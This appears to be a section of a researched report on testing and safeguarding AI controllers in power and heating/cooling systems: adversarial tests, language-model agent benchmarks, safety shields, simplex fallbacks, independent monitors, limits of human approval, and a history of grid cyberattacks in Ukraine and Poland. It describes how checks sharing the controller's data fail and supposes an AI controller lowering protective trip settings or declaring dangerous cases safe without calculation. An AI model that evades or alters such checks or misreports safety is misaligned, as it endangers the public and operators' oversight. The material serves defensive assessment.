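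Testing a controller only with random errors makes it look safer than it is. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021) reports on 200 test runs with the competition's grid tasks. The controller coped with random errors to some degree, but deliberately chosen errors cut its average reward by more than 75 per cent, and the grid failed much sooner. These results are five years old, and developers have tried to make newer controllers sturdier. One approach is to train the controller against an opponent. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) studies this approach for false readings. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) found that controllers trained against line disconnections did better even in a competition without an opponent.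 That result doesn't show how they would respond to a different kind of interference.

The same test is easy to plan for a chiller plant. With 50 sensors and four possible faults (a reading that is frozen, too high, too low or missing), there are 200 cases with a single fault. There are 1,225 pairs of sensors and 16 combinations of faults for each pair, which makes 19,600 cases with two faults. A computer can run all of these cases, single and double. If a single false reading makes the controller break a hard limit, the owner should stop the process, because sensors fail regularly even without an intruder.

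### Tests for language-model agents

An agent that writes a study or proposes switching orders needs a different kind of test, because it can explain a wrong calculation fluently. Two benchmarks published in June 2026 therefore recompute the physics and ignore how convincing the text sounds.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tests AI agents on 41 types of small engineering problem, such as choosing relay settings and scheduling generators. The strongest agents solved nearly all of them. Several smaller models, which a utility might prefer because they are cheap or can run on its own computers, averaged between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1. Their mistakes included a fault current a thousand times too small and battery schedules that broke the charge limits. One model scored 0.78 in one agent program and 0.44 in another, so an owner has to test the model together with the agent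 program that runs it.

The benchmark also contained a mistake. Three agents correctly identified the same faulty section of line, but the scoring program marked them all wrong. It shared code with the program that supplied the reference answers, so both made the same error. An owner can reduce this risk by having someone work out a few answers by hand. The test problems were also small, with only a few connection points each, and the agents didn't have to operate professional grid software.

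On a larger search task, agents did much worse. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) used a test grid with 46 lines and transformers, so 1,035 different pairs could fail together. Each agent had to find the 20 worst pairs but could check only 80. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 30 per cent of the 20 worst pairs on average, with large differences between the eight versions of the task. A simple rule that checked the most heavily loaded lines first found 52 per cent, and random choice found 8 per cent. None of the four language models tried to make the grid safer by changing the output of power stations, although they had a tool for it. The simulation left out voltage. Newer models than GPT-5.5 have since appeared, so the scores may already be out of date. *PowerBench* (September 2026) tests how agents look up and reason about information on power systems.

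Mylonas and colleagues also define a "false-safe" conclusion, in which an agent treats a dangerous case as secure without a calculation to support it. This mistake is especially serious because operators are unlikely to prepare for a failure they think has been ruled out. An assessor should ask for the false-safe rate as well as the share of tasks completed.

A broader review came out in July 2026. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, identify five failure modes in research on power-system agents:

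- Developers check that the agent's answers work in the cases they tried, but can't guarantee that it will avoid unsafe steps in other cases.
- Most tests use standard grids and prepared tasks, and leave out corrupted measurements, outdated network data and tools that stop working.
- Agents show their reasoning, but few studies check whether it is faithful or helps operators decide.
- Logs may record what the agent did without recording who approved it or who was responsible.
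- Every connected tool, database and memory store gives an intruder another possible way in, and researchers have done little systematic security testing.

The review treats these as gaps in the published research, and a private supplier may have done better. It recommends measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, how serious the violations are and how it responds when a person overrides it. The completion rate alone isn't enough. In one benchmark the review cites, on office tasks in a web browser, agents completed 24.3 per cent of the tasks, but only 15.0 per cent without breaking a rule.

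### Shadow running

In shadow running, the controller receives live readings and records the commands it would give, while the operators or the old rules run the plant. This is the first test with real delays, gaps and faulty sensors. Engineers can also check the simulator by simulating the same day and comparing the result with what happened.

Because nobody carries out the controller's commands, it never has to correct for their effects. If its commands would have let the water warm up at noon, the old controls keep the water cold anyway, and at one o'clock the controller starts again from a safe state. Small errors that would have added up if the controller were running the plant therefore look like separate, harmless disagreements with the old controls.

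Engineers can also test the model by having it predict the result of the command the operator actually gave, then comparing the prediction with the readings 15 minutes later. Where the model's suggestions differ most from the operators' commands, engineers should review the cases with the operators, who may know about a problem that isn't in the data, such as a broken valve. Sometimes the model's suggestion will be better. It is best to hide the suggestions from the operators on duty, because if they start to follow them, the two sets of decisions are no longer independent.

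### What a year without failure proves

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365, or 105,120, decisions a year. If each has the same independent chance p of causing a serious failure, the calculation used earlier for the 90 days of the Trane trials gives the chance of a year without one:

(1 − p)^105,120

A controller that fails three times a year on average has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a year without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, a failure-free year therefore rules out only average rates above three failures a year, or about one in 35,000 decisions if the controller decides every five minutes. The limit would still be three failures a year if the controller decided every second and made about 31.5 million decisions a year.

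Even this limit depends on the decisions being independent, and they aren't. The plant at 14:05 is in nearly the same state as at 14:00, so a controller that errs at one moment will probably err at the next. Suppose a controller works perfectly except during a severe three-day cold spell, which has a one-in-ten chance of occurring in any year. During the cold spell, all 864 of its decisions are wrong. That averages 86 bad decisions a year, far above the limit of three, yet nine out of ten year-long tests would show no failure.

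Stress tests have to cover conditions that do not occur in a normal year. If engineers simulate 300 different cold spells and the controller gets through all of them, the same calculation puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1 per cent per cold spell. With one such spell every ten years, that means at most one failure in about 1,000 years from this cause. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulator, and the 300 spells have to differ in ways that matter, such as wind, demand and which machines are out of service. If the controller fails once in the 300 runs, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 per cent. After a repair, the engineers need to test it on new cold spells, because the developers have seen the old ones.

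Passing a small test set is weak evidence that a controller is reliable. Even if a controller had completed all 24 weeks in the 2020 competition, it could still have failed in nearly 12 per cent of similar weeks.

### Limited live trials and wider use

The first live trial should cover equipment where the owner can tolerate the worst possible error, at hours when staff are present. Alternating days between the AI controller and the old controls, as in the Trane trials, gives a fair comparison. The trial should also include planned failures, because an untested fallback may not work in a real one. Staff can disconnect the controller's network cable or stop its program, and time how long the old system takes to resume control.

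A live trial can also reveal drift, a gradual change in the plant or its sensors that makes the model's training data out of date. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and minerals build up on the surfaces that transfer heat. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once, so the model may then be wrong in the opposite direction. Recalibrating a sensor causes the same kind of sudden change. Staff can detect gradual drift by plotting the prediction error every week and checking whether it is rising. For sudden changes, they should compare the error before and after each repair, and return to the old rules for a few days if the error has grown.

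Daily retraining can hide sensor drift. Suppose a water temperature sensor's reading falls 0.1 °C further below the true temperature each month, and the model is retrained on those readings every day. The model's prediction error stays small, but after two years the water is 2.4 °C warmer than the sensor shows. Staff need to check the sensor against a separate thermometer a few times a year.

If the trial succeeds, the owner can add sites in small groups, waiting for different weather before adding the next group. Each site needs its own checks. Luo and colleagues made a checklist from the data problems at their first site, which made the work at the second much quicker, but the second building still had its own equipment and limits. The replay, the unit tests and the simulated outages are quick enough to repeat for every new version of the model. A month of shadow running is impossible for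 a model that changes every day, so an owner who wants that test has to freeze the model and release new versions a few times a year.

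## Limits and fallbacks that do not depend on the AI

An AI controller can pass every test and still meet a situation the tests did not cover. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines run partly by learned models, recommends checks that operate while the plant is running, because nobody can yet verify a realistic learned system completely. These checks have to keep working when the controller is wrong, has crashed or is controlled by an intruder. The most dependable checks are in the equipment itself.

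### Protection and who can change its settings

A relief valve on a boiler opens when the pressure overcomes a spring. It contains no software, so no command can hold it shut. Many other protective devices are small computers whose limits an engineer can change from a laptop or, at some plants, over the network. The 3 °C chiller trip in the earlier example gives no protection if an AI controller, or someone using its password, can lower that limit to −5 °C.

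The assessor should therefore list everyone and everything that can change each protective setting. An AI controller may need to read these settings, but it does not need to change them. For the most dangerous equipment, the owner can choose devices that accept a new setting only after somebody turns a key on the device itself.

Protection reacts only to what it measures. If a heating plant sends out water at 60 °C on a January night, it breaks no limit on pressure or boiler temperature, so nothing trips while the flats get cold. A controller can also cause an outage by repeatedly pushing a machine past its limits and tripping it. After a second trip within a day, for example, the plant should go back to its old control rules until somebody finds the cause.

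### Limits on size and speed

A range limit sets the lowest and highest value a controller may request. It belongs in the PLC that receives the setpoint, so that it still applies if the AI's program fails.

One fixed range has to suit every day of the year, so it is usually too loose. If a district-heating controller may choose any supply temperature between 65 and 90 °C, it may choose 65 °C in a cold spell. A written rule can tie the limit to the weather:

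lowest allowed supply temperature = 75 °C − outdoor temperature

This invented rule gives 65 °C when it is 10 °C outside and 85 °C when it is −10 °C. It needs a reliable outdoor thermometer, preferably not the one the AI uses.

A rate limit caps how fast a value can change. The 400 MW of batteries in the earlier inventory could swing by 800 MW, from full charging to full discharging, in about a second. At 2 MW per second, that swing would take 400 seconds, and a mistaken command would move only 120 MW in the first minute. Other generators can compensate for a change that slow, and operators have some chance of stopping it. But batteries are valuable in an emergency because they can deliver full power almost at once, so the rate limit should apply to the AI's setpoint and not to the batteries' own response to frequency.

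Rate limits let slow mistakes through. A supply temperature that drops 0.5 °C an hour falls 10 °C in 20 hours without breaking a limit of 1 °C an hour, and only the range limit stops it. A pump that switches between 60 and 70 per cent speed every ten seconds may stay within both limits and still wear out, so the PLC should also count starts and reversals.

The owner also has to decide what happens to a command outside the limits. Some programs replace it with the nearest allowed value. If the controller sends a setpoint of 0 °C and the minimum is 4.4 °C, the chiller runs at 4.4 °C, an extreme setting based on an obviously faulty command. It is usually safer to keep the last accepted setpoint, alert the staff and return to the old rules if another command falls outside the limits.

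### How a safety shield works

Fixed limits look at one value at a time, but an action on a power grid changes the flow on many lines at once. A safety shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces an action when it would break a stated limit. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, published in April 2026, describes one that works like this:

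1. The learned policy proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line so that its power takes other routes.
2. A power-flow simulation, which calculates how power spreads over a network, predicts the loading of every line after that action, as a percentage of what the line can carry.
3. If every predicted loading is at or below 100 per cent, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the shield searches a short list of prepared actions for a safe one that changes as little as possible from the proposal, and carries that out.

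Suppose three lines carry 82, 91 and 74 per cent of their limits, and the policy proposes disconnecting the third. The simulation predicts 97 per cent on the first line and 112 per cent on the second, so the shield rejects the action. It then tries shifting 50 MW of output from one power station to another, predicts 88, 95 and 70 per cent, and accepts.

Much of the research on safe learning uses weaker methods. Su and colleagues distinguish methods that can, in theory, guarantee a limit, including shields, from those that only encourage the controller to respect it, such as a penalty in the reward. A limit on the average over time is also weak, because the controller can meet it despite an hour of dangerous voltage, and most limits on a power grid have to hold at every moment.

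*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a safety layer that makes the smallest correction needed to keep a system within its limits when settings vary smoothly, with data-centre cooling as one motivating case. The layer uses a model of how strongly each action affects a measured quantity. Suppose a data hall is at 26 °C with a limit of 27 °C, and the model predicts that each extra degree in the chilled water adds 0.5 °C to the hall by the next decision. If the controller tries to raise the water temperature by 3 °C, the predicted hall temperature is 27.5 °C, so the layer cuts the increase to 2 °C. In simulations where an object had to stay inside boundaries, this layer prevented every violation during training. But the layer learns the 0.5 from past data. If the true figure is 0.8, it will allow an increase that takes the hall to 27.6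 °C, above the limit.

A shield that looks one step ahead can also approve an action after which every later option overloads something. The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the loss of any one line, so simulating only the current lines is not enough. The shield would have to repeat the simulation with each line missing, which on a grid of 59 lines means 60 simulations per proposal instead of one.

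### The April 2026 experiment

Gitesh Malik of Delhi Technological University tested the shield in the simulator Grid2Op. Each run (episode) lasted at most 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. The results below come from the small grid the controllers were trained on.

| Conditions | Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Shield interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
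| Normal, 30 episodes | Learned policy, no shield | 164.3 | 92% | – |
| | Learned policy with shield | 187.6 | 89% | not given |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 96% | not given |
| Forced line outage, 20 episodes | Learned policy, no shield | 50.35 | 121% | 0 |
| | Learned policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200.0 | 85% | 0.25 |

After a forced outage, the shielded policy lasted about three times as long as the unshielded one. Its peak loading still averaged 114 per cent, although the shield was supposed to keep every line within 100. The outage may have overloaded lines before the controller could act, and the controller could only do nothing or disconnect one more line, which seldom relieves an overload. The best controller had an upper level that chose goals for a lower level to carry out. It needed the shield only once in four runs, so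 most of its advantage seems to come from a better policy.

On a larger grid, the shield did not affect survival, because all four versions of the controller lasted the full 200 steps, including those without a shield.

This evidence is thin, because even 20 successful runs out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent per run, by the calculation used for the Trane trials. The shield also made its predictions with the same simulator that stood in for the grid, so they were far better than a real operator could expect. Malik acknowledges that real use would need a fast and reliable model of the grid. The write-up is also inconsistent, giving the shield's limit as 100 per cent in one place and 98 in another, and it still contains a drafting note about replacing the figures. Other researchers would have to repeat the experiment before an owner could rely on its results.

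### Returning to a simple controller

A shield corrects single actions, whereas the simplex architecture replaces the whole controller. *GURU* (2026), which applies the idea to teams of AI agents, traces it to work by Sha in 2001. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that selects which of them runs the plant. The Trane plants followed much the same pattern when they returned to their sequence of operations.

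The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still rescue the plant. Engineers call the set of states from which it can do so its region of attraction. The data hall from the earlier example warms by a little over 1 °C per minute without cooling, and its servers tolerate 35 °C. If the chillers need five minutes to restart, the hall warms by nearly 6 °C in that time, so the monitor has to switch before the air reaches about 29 °C. If it waits until 32 °C, the hall overheats even if the simple controller works correctly. If the air warms at 25 °C per minute, the upper limit calculated earlier, no switching temperature is low enough, and the owner needs a tank of cold water to cool the hall while the chillers restart.

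The exact boundary of the safe region is usually unknown, so engineers certify a smaller region that they can prove safe, which reduces efficiency. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that the size of the certified region limits how much freedom the high-performance controller gets. They also note that filters that correct each action can cause chattering (rapid switching back and forth).

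Simplex systems can oscillate too, and Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers may make a plant unstable. The usual remedy is a gap between the threshold for leaving AI control and the threshold for returning to it. The data hall might leave AI control at 29 °C and return only after an hour below 25 °C, with an operator's agreement. The old controller's PID loops can wind up while it is idle, which could make the plant lurch at the handover, so engineers have to make the loops follow the plant's actual settings until then.

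Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a balancing pendulum and a small rover, where the fallback prevented failures caused by the learned component. They ran the trusted and untrusted parts on one chip, with software keeping them apart, because robots have little room. A power station has plenty of room, so its owner can put the monitor and the simple controller on a separate device.

A fallback can cause trouble when many plants use it at once. If thirty batteries under AI control are delivering 500 MW and all switch to a fallback that stops them, the grid suddenly loses 500 MW. The Virginia data centres disconnected together like this under conventional automation. A better fallback holds the battery's present output, then reduces it over several minutes.

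*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, recommends setting thresholds for leaving AI control and keeping the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. A threshold can be based on the plant's condition, as in the data hall, or on the AI's performance, for example when its prediction error doubles or its answer arrives late.

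### A check that shares the controller's data

A shield or monitor that reads the same data as the AI controller will repeat any mistake caused by errors in that data. Engineers often state voltage as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.00 is nominal, and the upper limit on an ordinary American distribution line is 1.05. Suppose the true voltage is 1.048, but a faulty sensor reads 1.035. The AI controller proposes letting a solar farm produce more, which would raise the voltage by 0.010. A shield using the same sensor would calculate a new voltage of 1.045 and allow the change, but the true voltage would rise to 1.058, above the limit.

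| | Voltage now | Predicted after the action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield using the faulty sensor | 1.035 | 1.045 | Approve |
| Shield using an independent meter | 1.048 | 1.058 | Reject |
| What would really happen | 1.048 | 1.058 | Over the limit |

The agreement between the controller and the first shield is worthless, even if the shield's simulation is perfect, because both started from the same incorrect reading of 1.035. The independent meter reveals the error, and staff can also tell from the 0.013 gap between the two readings that one of the instruments needs repair.

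Real meters also have small errors. The independent meter would have to read at least 0.008 too low to let this action through. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.0033, that happens less than 1 per cent of the time. The meter would also block some safe actions, including about 38 per cent of those that would really end at 1.049. The owner therefore gives up some solar output near the limit in return for fewer violations.

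*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) reports that in simulations of a distribution grid, a check that used the same corrupted data as the controller approved most unsafe requests, while a check with independent readings stopped nearly all of them.

Shared data has misled conventional control systems that use no AI. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes a data link that failed on 9 January 2019 and froze the readings from four power lines between Germany and Austria. The German grid company TenneT had a main and a backup value for each line, but its equipment copied both from the same reading. The program that balances generation therefore received two matching, wrong numbers, and its calculation of the regional imbalance was off by up to 1,000 MW. Austria's program took its readings from another source and had no problem.

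The error lasted 44 hours and lowered the frequency by 0.03 Hz on average. ENTSO-E's *Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* notes that such a deviation is usually harmless alone but can make another disturbance worse. On the evening of 10 January, the deviation coincided with the dip that often occurs when power stations change schedules on the hour, and the frequency fell to 49.808 Hz. Automatic cuts then reduced supply to French industrial customers who had agreed to them by 1,250 MW within five seconds, and the frequency recovered.

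The other failure happened two nights after the first began, at a power station in Florida. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) explains that the plant computed the output of its steam turbine three times and accepted a value when two of the three matched. All three calculations used the same voltage input, which had a loose connection. The plant therefore measured only two-thirds of the true output, as NERC's *Oscillation Analysis Webinar* (2019) reports. Because steam and measured electrical output no longer matched, the controls shut valves to keep the turbine from overspeeding. Output fell, the apparent mismatch vanished, the valves reopened, and the cycle repeated every four seconds.

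The turbine's output swung by about 200 MW. The swings happened to match the rhythm of a natural oscillation of the eastern grid, so they spread as far as New England, where power swung by about 50 MW. The plant's protective relays had their own voltage input, which correctly read normal, so they did not respond to the swings. NERC recommended that turbine controls have no single point of failure, and that designers consider tripping the unit when such an alarm persists.

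A second copy of a device protects against a broken part but has the same design errors. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is a fault shared by every copy of a program, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also recommends different algorithms or kinds of sensor. Different designs still don't guarantee independence, because separate teams may misread the same ambiguous specification. Having one language model review another's proposals gives even weaker protection, since both have probably learned from much of the same text. CISA advises against letting such models make safety decisions at all.

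An assessor can trace each check back to the instrument where its data starts, noting every shared cable, server, database and supplier. At TenneT, both values would have traced back to the same data link. The assessor can then add a false offset to one sensor and see whether anything blocks the controller's next bad action.

### What approval by a person adds

CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. It also encourages training staff to check AI output against what they notice themselves, such as a room that feels hot or a pump that sounds wrong, since the model may not have that information. But a person who only reads the controller's screen depends on the same data as the controller. On 10 January 2019 TenneT's staff checked the program's inputs and found them normal, then phoned neighbouring companies, and the figures seemed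 to match. They found the fault the next morning, when they compared the inputs with measurements from different locations.

Operators also have limited time to review the AI's proposals. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day, and reviewing each for a minute would take nearly five hours. If one proposal in 10,000 is dangerous, a dangerous one appears about every 35 days, after thousands of sensible ones. By then many operators will approve proposals out of habit. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can miss critical information when the AI misses it too.

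Managers can measure this habit. Airport security software sometimes inserts an image of a weapon into a scan to see whether the screener notices, and a control room could test operators the same way by inserting bad proposals. If the operator approves one, the program records the mistake and doesn't carry out the action. If operators catch only half of the planted errors, the owner should assume that their approval will stop at most half of the real ones.

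Alarms compete for operators' attention. In Florida, the alarm that would have explained the valves' behavior went off, but the operators couldn't see it. They investigated two other alarms while the regional grid operator kept phoning to ask what was wrong. Elsewhere, the hotline between the grid's coordinators was out of order, and they at first misidentified the source of the problem. The plant's superintendent decided to trip the turbine after 18 minutes. An AI controller that raises false alarms adds to the operators' workload.

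Operators also lose skills they no longer use. Someone who once ran the chillers by hand every week may do it twice a year after the AI takes over, and the next time will probably be in an emergency. Running the plant without the AI one day a month keeps people in practice and tests the fallback, but loses about 3 per cent of the AI's savings.

### Decisions too fast for a person

The Florida staff needed 18 minutes even though they were at their desks. The times below, taken from the earlier examples, show where approval is possible.

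| Event | Time available | What has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit on a line | About a tenth of a second | Protective relays |
| Loss of 1.5 GW on a grid with little stored energy | About 3 seconds before relays cut off customers, if nothing responds | Governors and batteries |
| Voltage rising as in Spain in 2025 | 22 seconds from the first large disconnection to loss of step | Automatic voltage control and protection |
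| Cooling stops in a full data hall | Half a minute to ten minutes | Stored cold water, automatic restart, server shutdown |
| A freezer's defrost heater stays on | About half an hour | A separate cut-out, then a technician |
| Heating too weak for the weather | Hours | A person, if an alarm compares heat delivered with heat needed |

For the first four, a person cannot give permission in time. The owner has to rely on protection and other automatic devices, which an AI controller should not be able to delay or block. If the design needs the AI to react within seconds, it has a gap that a conventional device should fill.

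People can properly approve less urgent decisions, such as widening the AI's limits, changing a trip setting, installing a new model or returning to AI control after a fallback. They can also approve a range in advance. A heating operator might look at the forecast each morning and allow supply temperatures between 80 and 88 °C for the day, which takes one careful decision instead of 288 quick ones. If a range expires and nobody has approved a new one, the plant should go back to its old rules.

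## Attacks that cut power, or tried to

Limits, shields and fallbacks have to work against intruders as well as against a controller's own mistakes. Publicly known attacks through control systems have cut customers' electricity only a few times, always in Ukraine. Attacks in Poland and Britain stopped machinery, but no customer is known to have lost supply. Nothing published about these attacks suggests that a plant was using an AI controller. The only sign of AI is a file-destroying program, probably written by a language model, that the intruders used against a manufacturer.

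### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, staff at an electricity distributor in western Ukraine watched intruders move the pointer on a control-room screen and open circuit breakers. Within about half an hour, the intruders had done the same at two other distributors. American investigators who travelled to Ukraine estimated that about 225,000 customers lost power. Security Affairs' *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland's power grid* gives around 230,000 people, and TechRider's *Celebra grupare de hackeri Sandworm, asociată GRU, ar fi atacat cibernetic infrastructura* gives more than 230,000 homes. A customer is an account, usually a household, so the outage probably affected at least twice as many people as customers.

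The intruders had sent infected email attachments to office staff months earlier. They collected passwords and then entered the control systems through the companies' own remote access. They opened the breakers themselves, using the same screens as the operators. Before leaving, they wiped computers and ruined the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms, so the operators could not close the breakers remotely. The malware only helped the intruders get in and slowed the recovery, although Security Affairs calls the result the first malware-induced blackout.

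Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and all customers had power again within about six hours. Ukraine's energy ministry put the undelivered electricity at 73 megawatt-hours, about 0.015 per cent of the country's daily consumption. Repairing the control systems took much longer, and the distributors ran parts of their networks manually for months.

This recovery depended on breakers that still worked without a computer and on enough people who knew how to use them. If an attack opens the breakers at 30 substations and each takes a crew an hour, including the drive, ten crews need three hours and two crews need 15 hours. An assessor can make the same calculation for any owner, using the number of staff on duty on a holiday night.

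In the second attack, malware sent the switching commands. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, a transmission substation north of Kyiv shut down, and the city lost about 200 MW, roughly a fifth of its consumption at that hour. Staff restored the supply by hand in a little over an hour. The Slovak security company ESET later analysed the malware and named it Industroyer. Industroyer could send commands in the protocols that substation equipment uses, so the attackers didn't have to send each one themselves.

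Industroyer also contained a part meant to make protective relays stop responding. Dragos, the industrial security company that investigated the Lviv heating attack, has suggested that the intruders expected staff to reconnect the lines by hand while the relays were disabled. A fault then could have destroyed equipment and turned an hour-long outage into one lasting months. That part of the program failed, apparently because of a programming mistake. After an attack, staff should check that the relays respond before closing a breaker, even with customers waiting.

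The attribution of both attacks is strong. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included these two, but no court has tried them. Security companies call their unit Sandworm. Dragos blames both attacks on a group it calls ELECTRUM, and its *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* notes technical and operational overlaps between ELECTRUM and Sandworm.

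### Ukraine during the war

In April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer-emergency team and ESET found a new version of Industroyer at a regional power company. The intruders had set it to open breakers on the evening of 8 April and had prepared wipers, programs that destroy files, to slow the recovery. Officials said the defenders had stopped the attack in time and it could have left about two million people without power. An early government document that reached the press reported that nine substations had been temporarily switched off, but an official later called this a mistake. The claim that nobody lost power therefore depends on statements from a government at war, which had reasons not to tell the attackers what had worked.

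The attack of 10 October 2022 did cut power. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described it in November 2023 and blamed Sandworm. The intruders may have had access to a substation's control system for up to three months. They opened the breakers with commands built into the control software, a version its maker no longer supported. Two days later they ran data-wiping malware on the victim's office computers, which may also have destroyed evidence.

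Mandiant did not publish where the outage happened, how many customers it affected or how long it lasted. Russia launched a large missile attack on Ukrainian cities on the same day, so customers could not easily have told which attack had cut their power. The intruders may have timed the outage to coincide with the missiles, but Mandiant did not have enough evidence to be sure.

A defender who looks only for malware could miss an attack like this one, because the switching commands came from legitimate software. The commands are easier to spot. If several breakers open within a minute without a written switching order, someone should phone the substation.

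### The Polish wind and solar farms

Poland has published the fullest account of any recent attack. On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, intruders began destroying equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* published a month later by CERT Polska, the national computer-emergency team.

The intruders entered at the grid connection points, the unstaffed substations where a farm's electricity passes into the local distribution network. At each one, a small computer called a remote terminal unit sends readings from the farm to the distribution company and relays the company's orders back. Every site had a remote-access device that was exposed to the internet and required only a password. Some of these devices had lacked important security fixes for long periods. CERT Polska also learned that companies in this industry often use the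 same accounts and passwords at several sites, which may explain how the intruders got into so many. Much of the equipment inside the substations still had its factory password.

The intruders disabled the remote terminal units, some of the computers that display the state of the substation and, in two cases, protective relays. The farms kept generating, because turbines and solar inverters can run without commands from the distribution company, but the company's operators could no longer monitor or control them. This is less serious than a power cut, though operators in Spain had trouble in 2025 partly because they could not see the output of small solar installations. A farm without working relays also relies on protection elsewhere to disconnect a short circuit.

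Dragos said the attack had disabled key equipment beyond repair (The Hacker News, 2026). According to CERT Polska, the intruders also had enough access to interrupt generation. By wrecking the remote terminal units, they gave up one way of switching the farms off. Perhaps they didn't know how to use the equipment, or only wanted to break it.

Small precautions limited the damage. The destruction was partly automated, working through the devices in order, and when it failed on one device it skipped the rest of that part of the network. One device with a changed password could therefore protect those after it. Where the display computers had their own password, the intruders tried to guess it, failed and left those computers undamaged. The two relays had a factory account that would have been disabled if the maker's installation instructions had been followed.

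### The large heating plant

On the same day, the intruders tried to erase the computers of a large CHP plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska found traces of an intruder in the plant's network from March 2025. Over the following months, somebody copied passwords and examined the computers connected with industrial control. An intruder was active again late in the year, using remote-access accounts that required only a password. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that this was the same group, although the pattern suggests it was. The Lviv heating attack also came about nine months after the intruders first got in, so defenders may have months to find intruders before they attack.

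When the intruders sent out their wiper on 29 December, security software that watches the behaviour of individual computers blocked it, and the heating stayed on. A wiper destroys files but does not move valves, so if it had worked, the boilers might have continued for a while on their own controllers, with staff unable to see much of the plant. It isn't clear from the published findings how long staff could have run the plant that way in a snowstorm.

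The intruders also attacked a manufacturing company that day with a different wiper. CERT Polska thinks a language model probably wrote most of this wiper. One of its functions contains nonsensical comments that a human programmer is unlikely to have written. The function overwrites only parts of each file, presumably to save time, but its method takes longer than overwriting the whole file. The wiper's code is the only sign of AI in the Polish attacks.

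### The smaller heating plant

Another attack on 29 December was not described publicly for seven months, although a minister had mentioned two CHP plants in January. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, describes this attack, in which the intruders did stop machinery at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

The intruders reached the heating plant through one of the wind farms. Distribution companies often connect to remote equipment over a private mobile network, a closed data service from a phone company, and they tend to trust it because outsiders cannot dial in. On this network, any device could contact any other. From the wind farm, the intruders found a controller at the heating plant that was on the same network and still had its factory password. That controller was also connected to the plant's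 control systems.

| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The intruders begin searching the mobile network and reach the plant |
| 21 December (a Sunday) | They map the plant's internal network |
| 25 December | They connect to three PLCs |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | They return |
| About 7:00 | The attack on the control systems interrupts production |
| About 7:30 | Staff begin the recovery, with the intruders still in the network |
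| About 10:10 | The intruders' activity in the plant ends |

The intruders stopped the PLCs and locked them with a password. This shut down the steam turbine and the process water treatment system, which halted the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. They also reset ten network devices and gave them unusable addresses to delay repairs. Staff returned the PLCs to their factory settings and restored the control programs from backups. CERT Polska calls the outage short-term but doesn't give its length. It credits the operators' quick response with preventing any loss of heat or electricity to customers.

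Because buildings and pipes hold heat, a stoppage of an hour or two at seven in the morning could pass without complaint. But the intruders stayed in the network for more than two and a half hours after the repairs began and might have stopped the PLCs again. It is safer to cut the outside connections before reloading the programs.

The factory reset made the repair quick but erased the logs in the PLCs. The intruders had damaged the controller they came through, and the laboratory recovered nothing from it. CERT Polska's analysts had to work backwards from the stopped turbine to the wind farm, which took more than three months. The stoppage almost went uninvestigated. Maintenance was under way at the plant that morning, so its managers assumed a contractor had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew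 about the other attacks.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that entered a plant's control network through a private mobile network. In its survey, many Polish users had the same open configuration, and it believes the configuration is widespread abroad. It advises plants to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet unless they can check how it is set up. The advice also applies to an AI controller that receives weather data or grid prices over such a network.

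### How close Poland came to a blackout

In mid-January, two weeks before the technical findings appeared, digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said that Poland had come "very close to a blackout". Antoniuk, in *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia*, also quotes him as calling the attack a deliberate attempt to cut off Poles' electricity. Prime Minister Donald Tusk was much calmer, saying that the defences had worked and that critical infrastructure had not been under threat at any point, according to TechRider.

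CERT Polska's findings are closer to Tusk's version. The company that runs the national transmission grid saw no effect on the grid's stability. CERT Polska says the grid would have remained stable in the conditions of those days even if all 30 farms had stopped generating at once.

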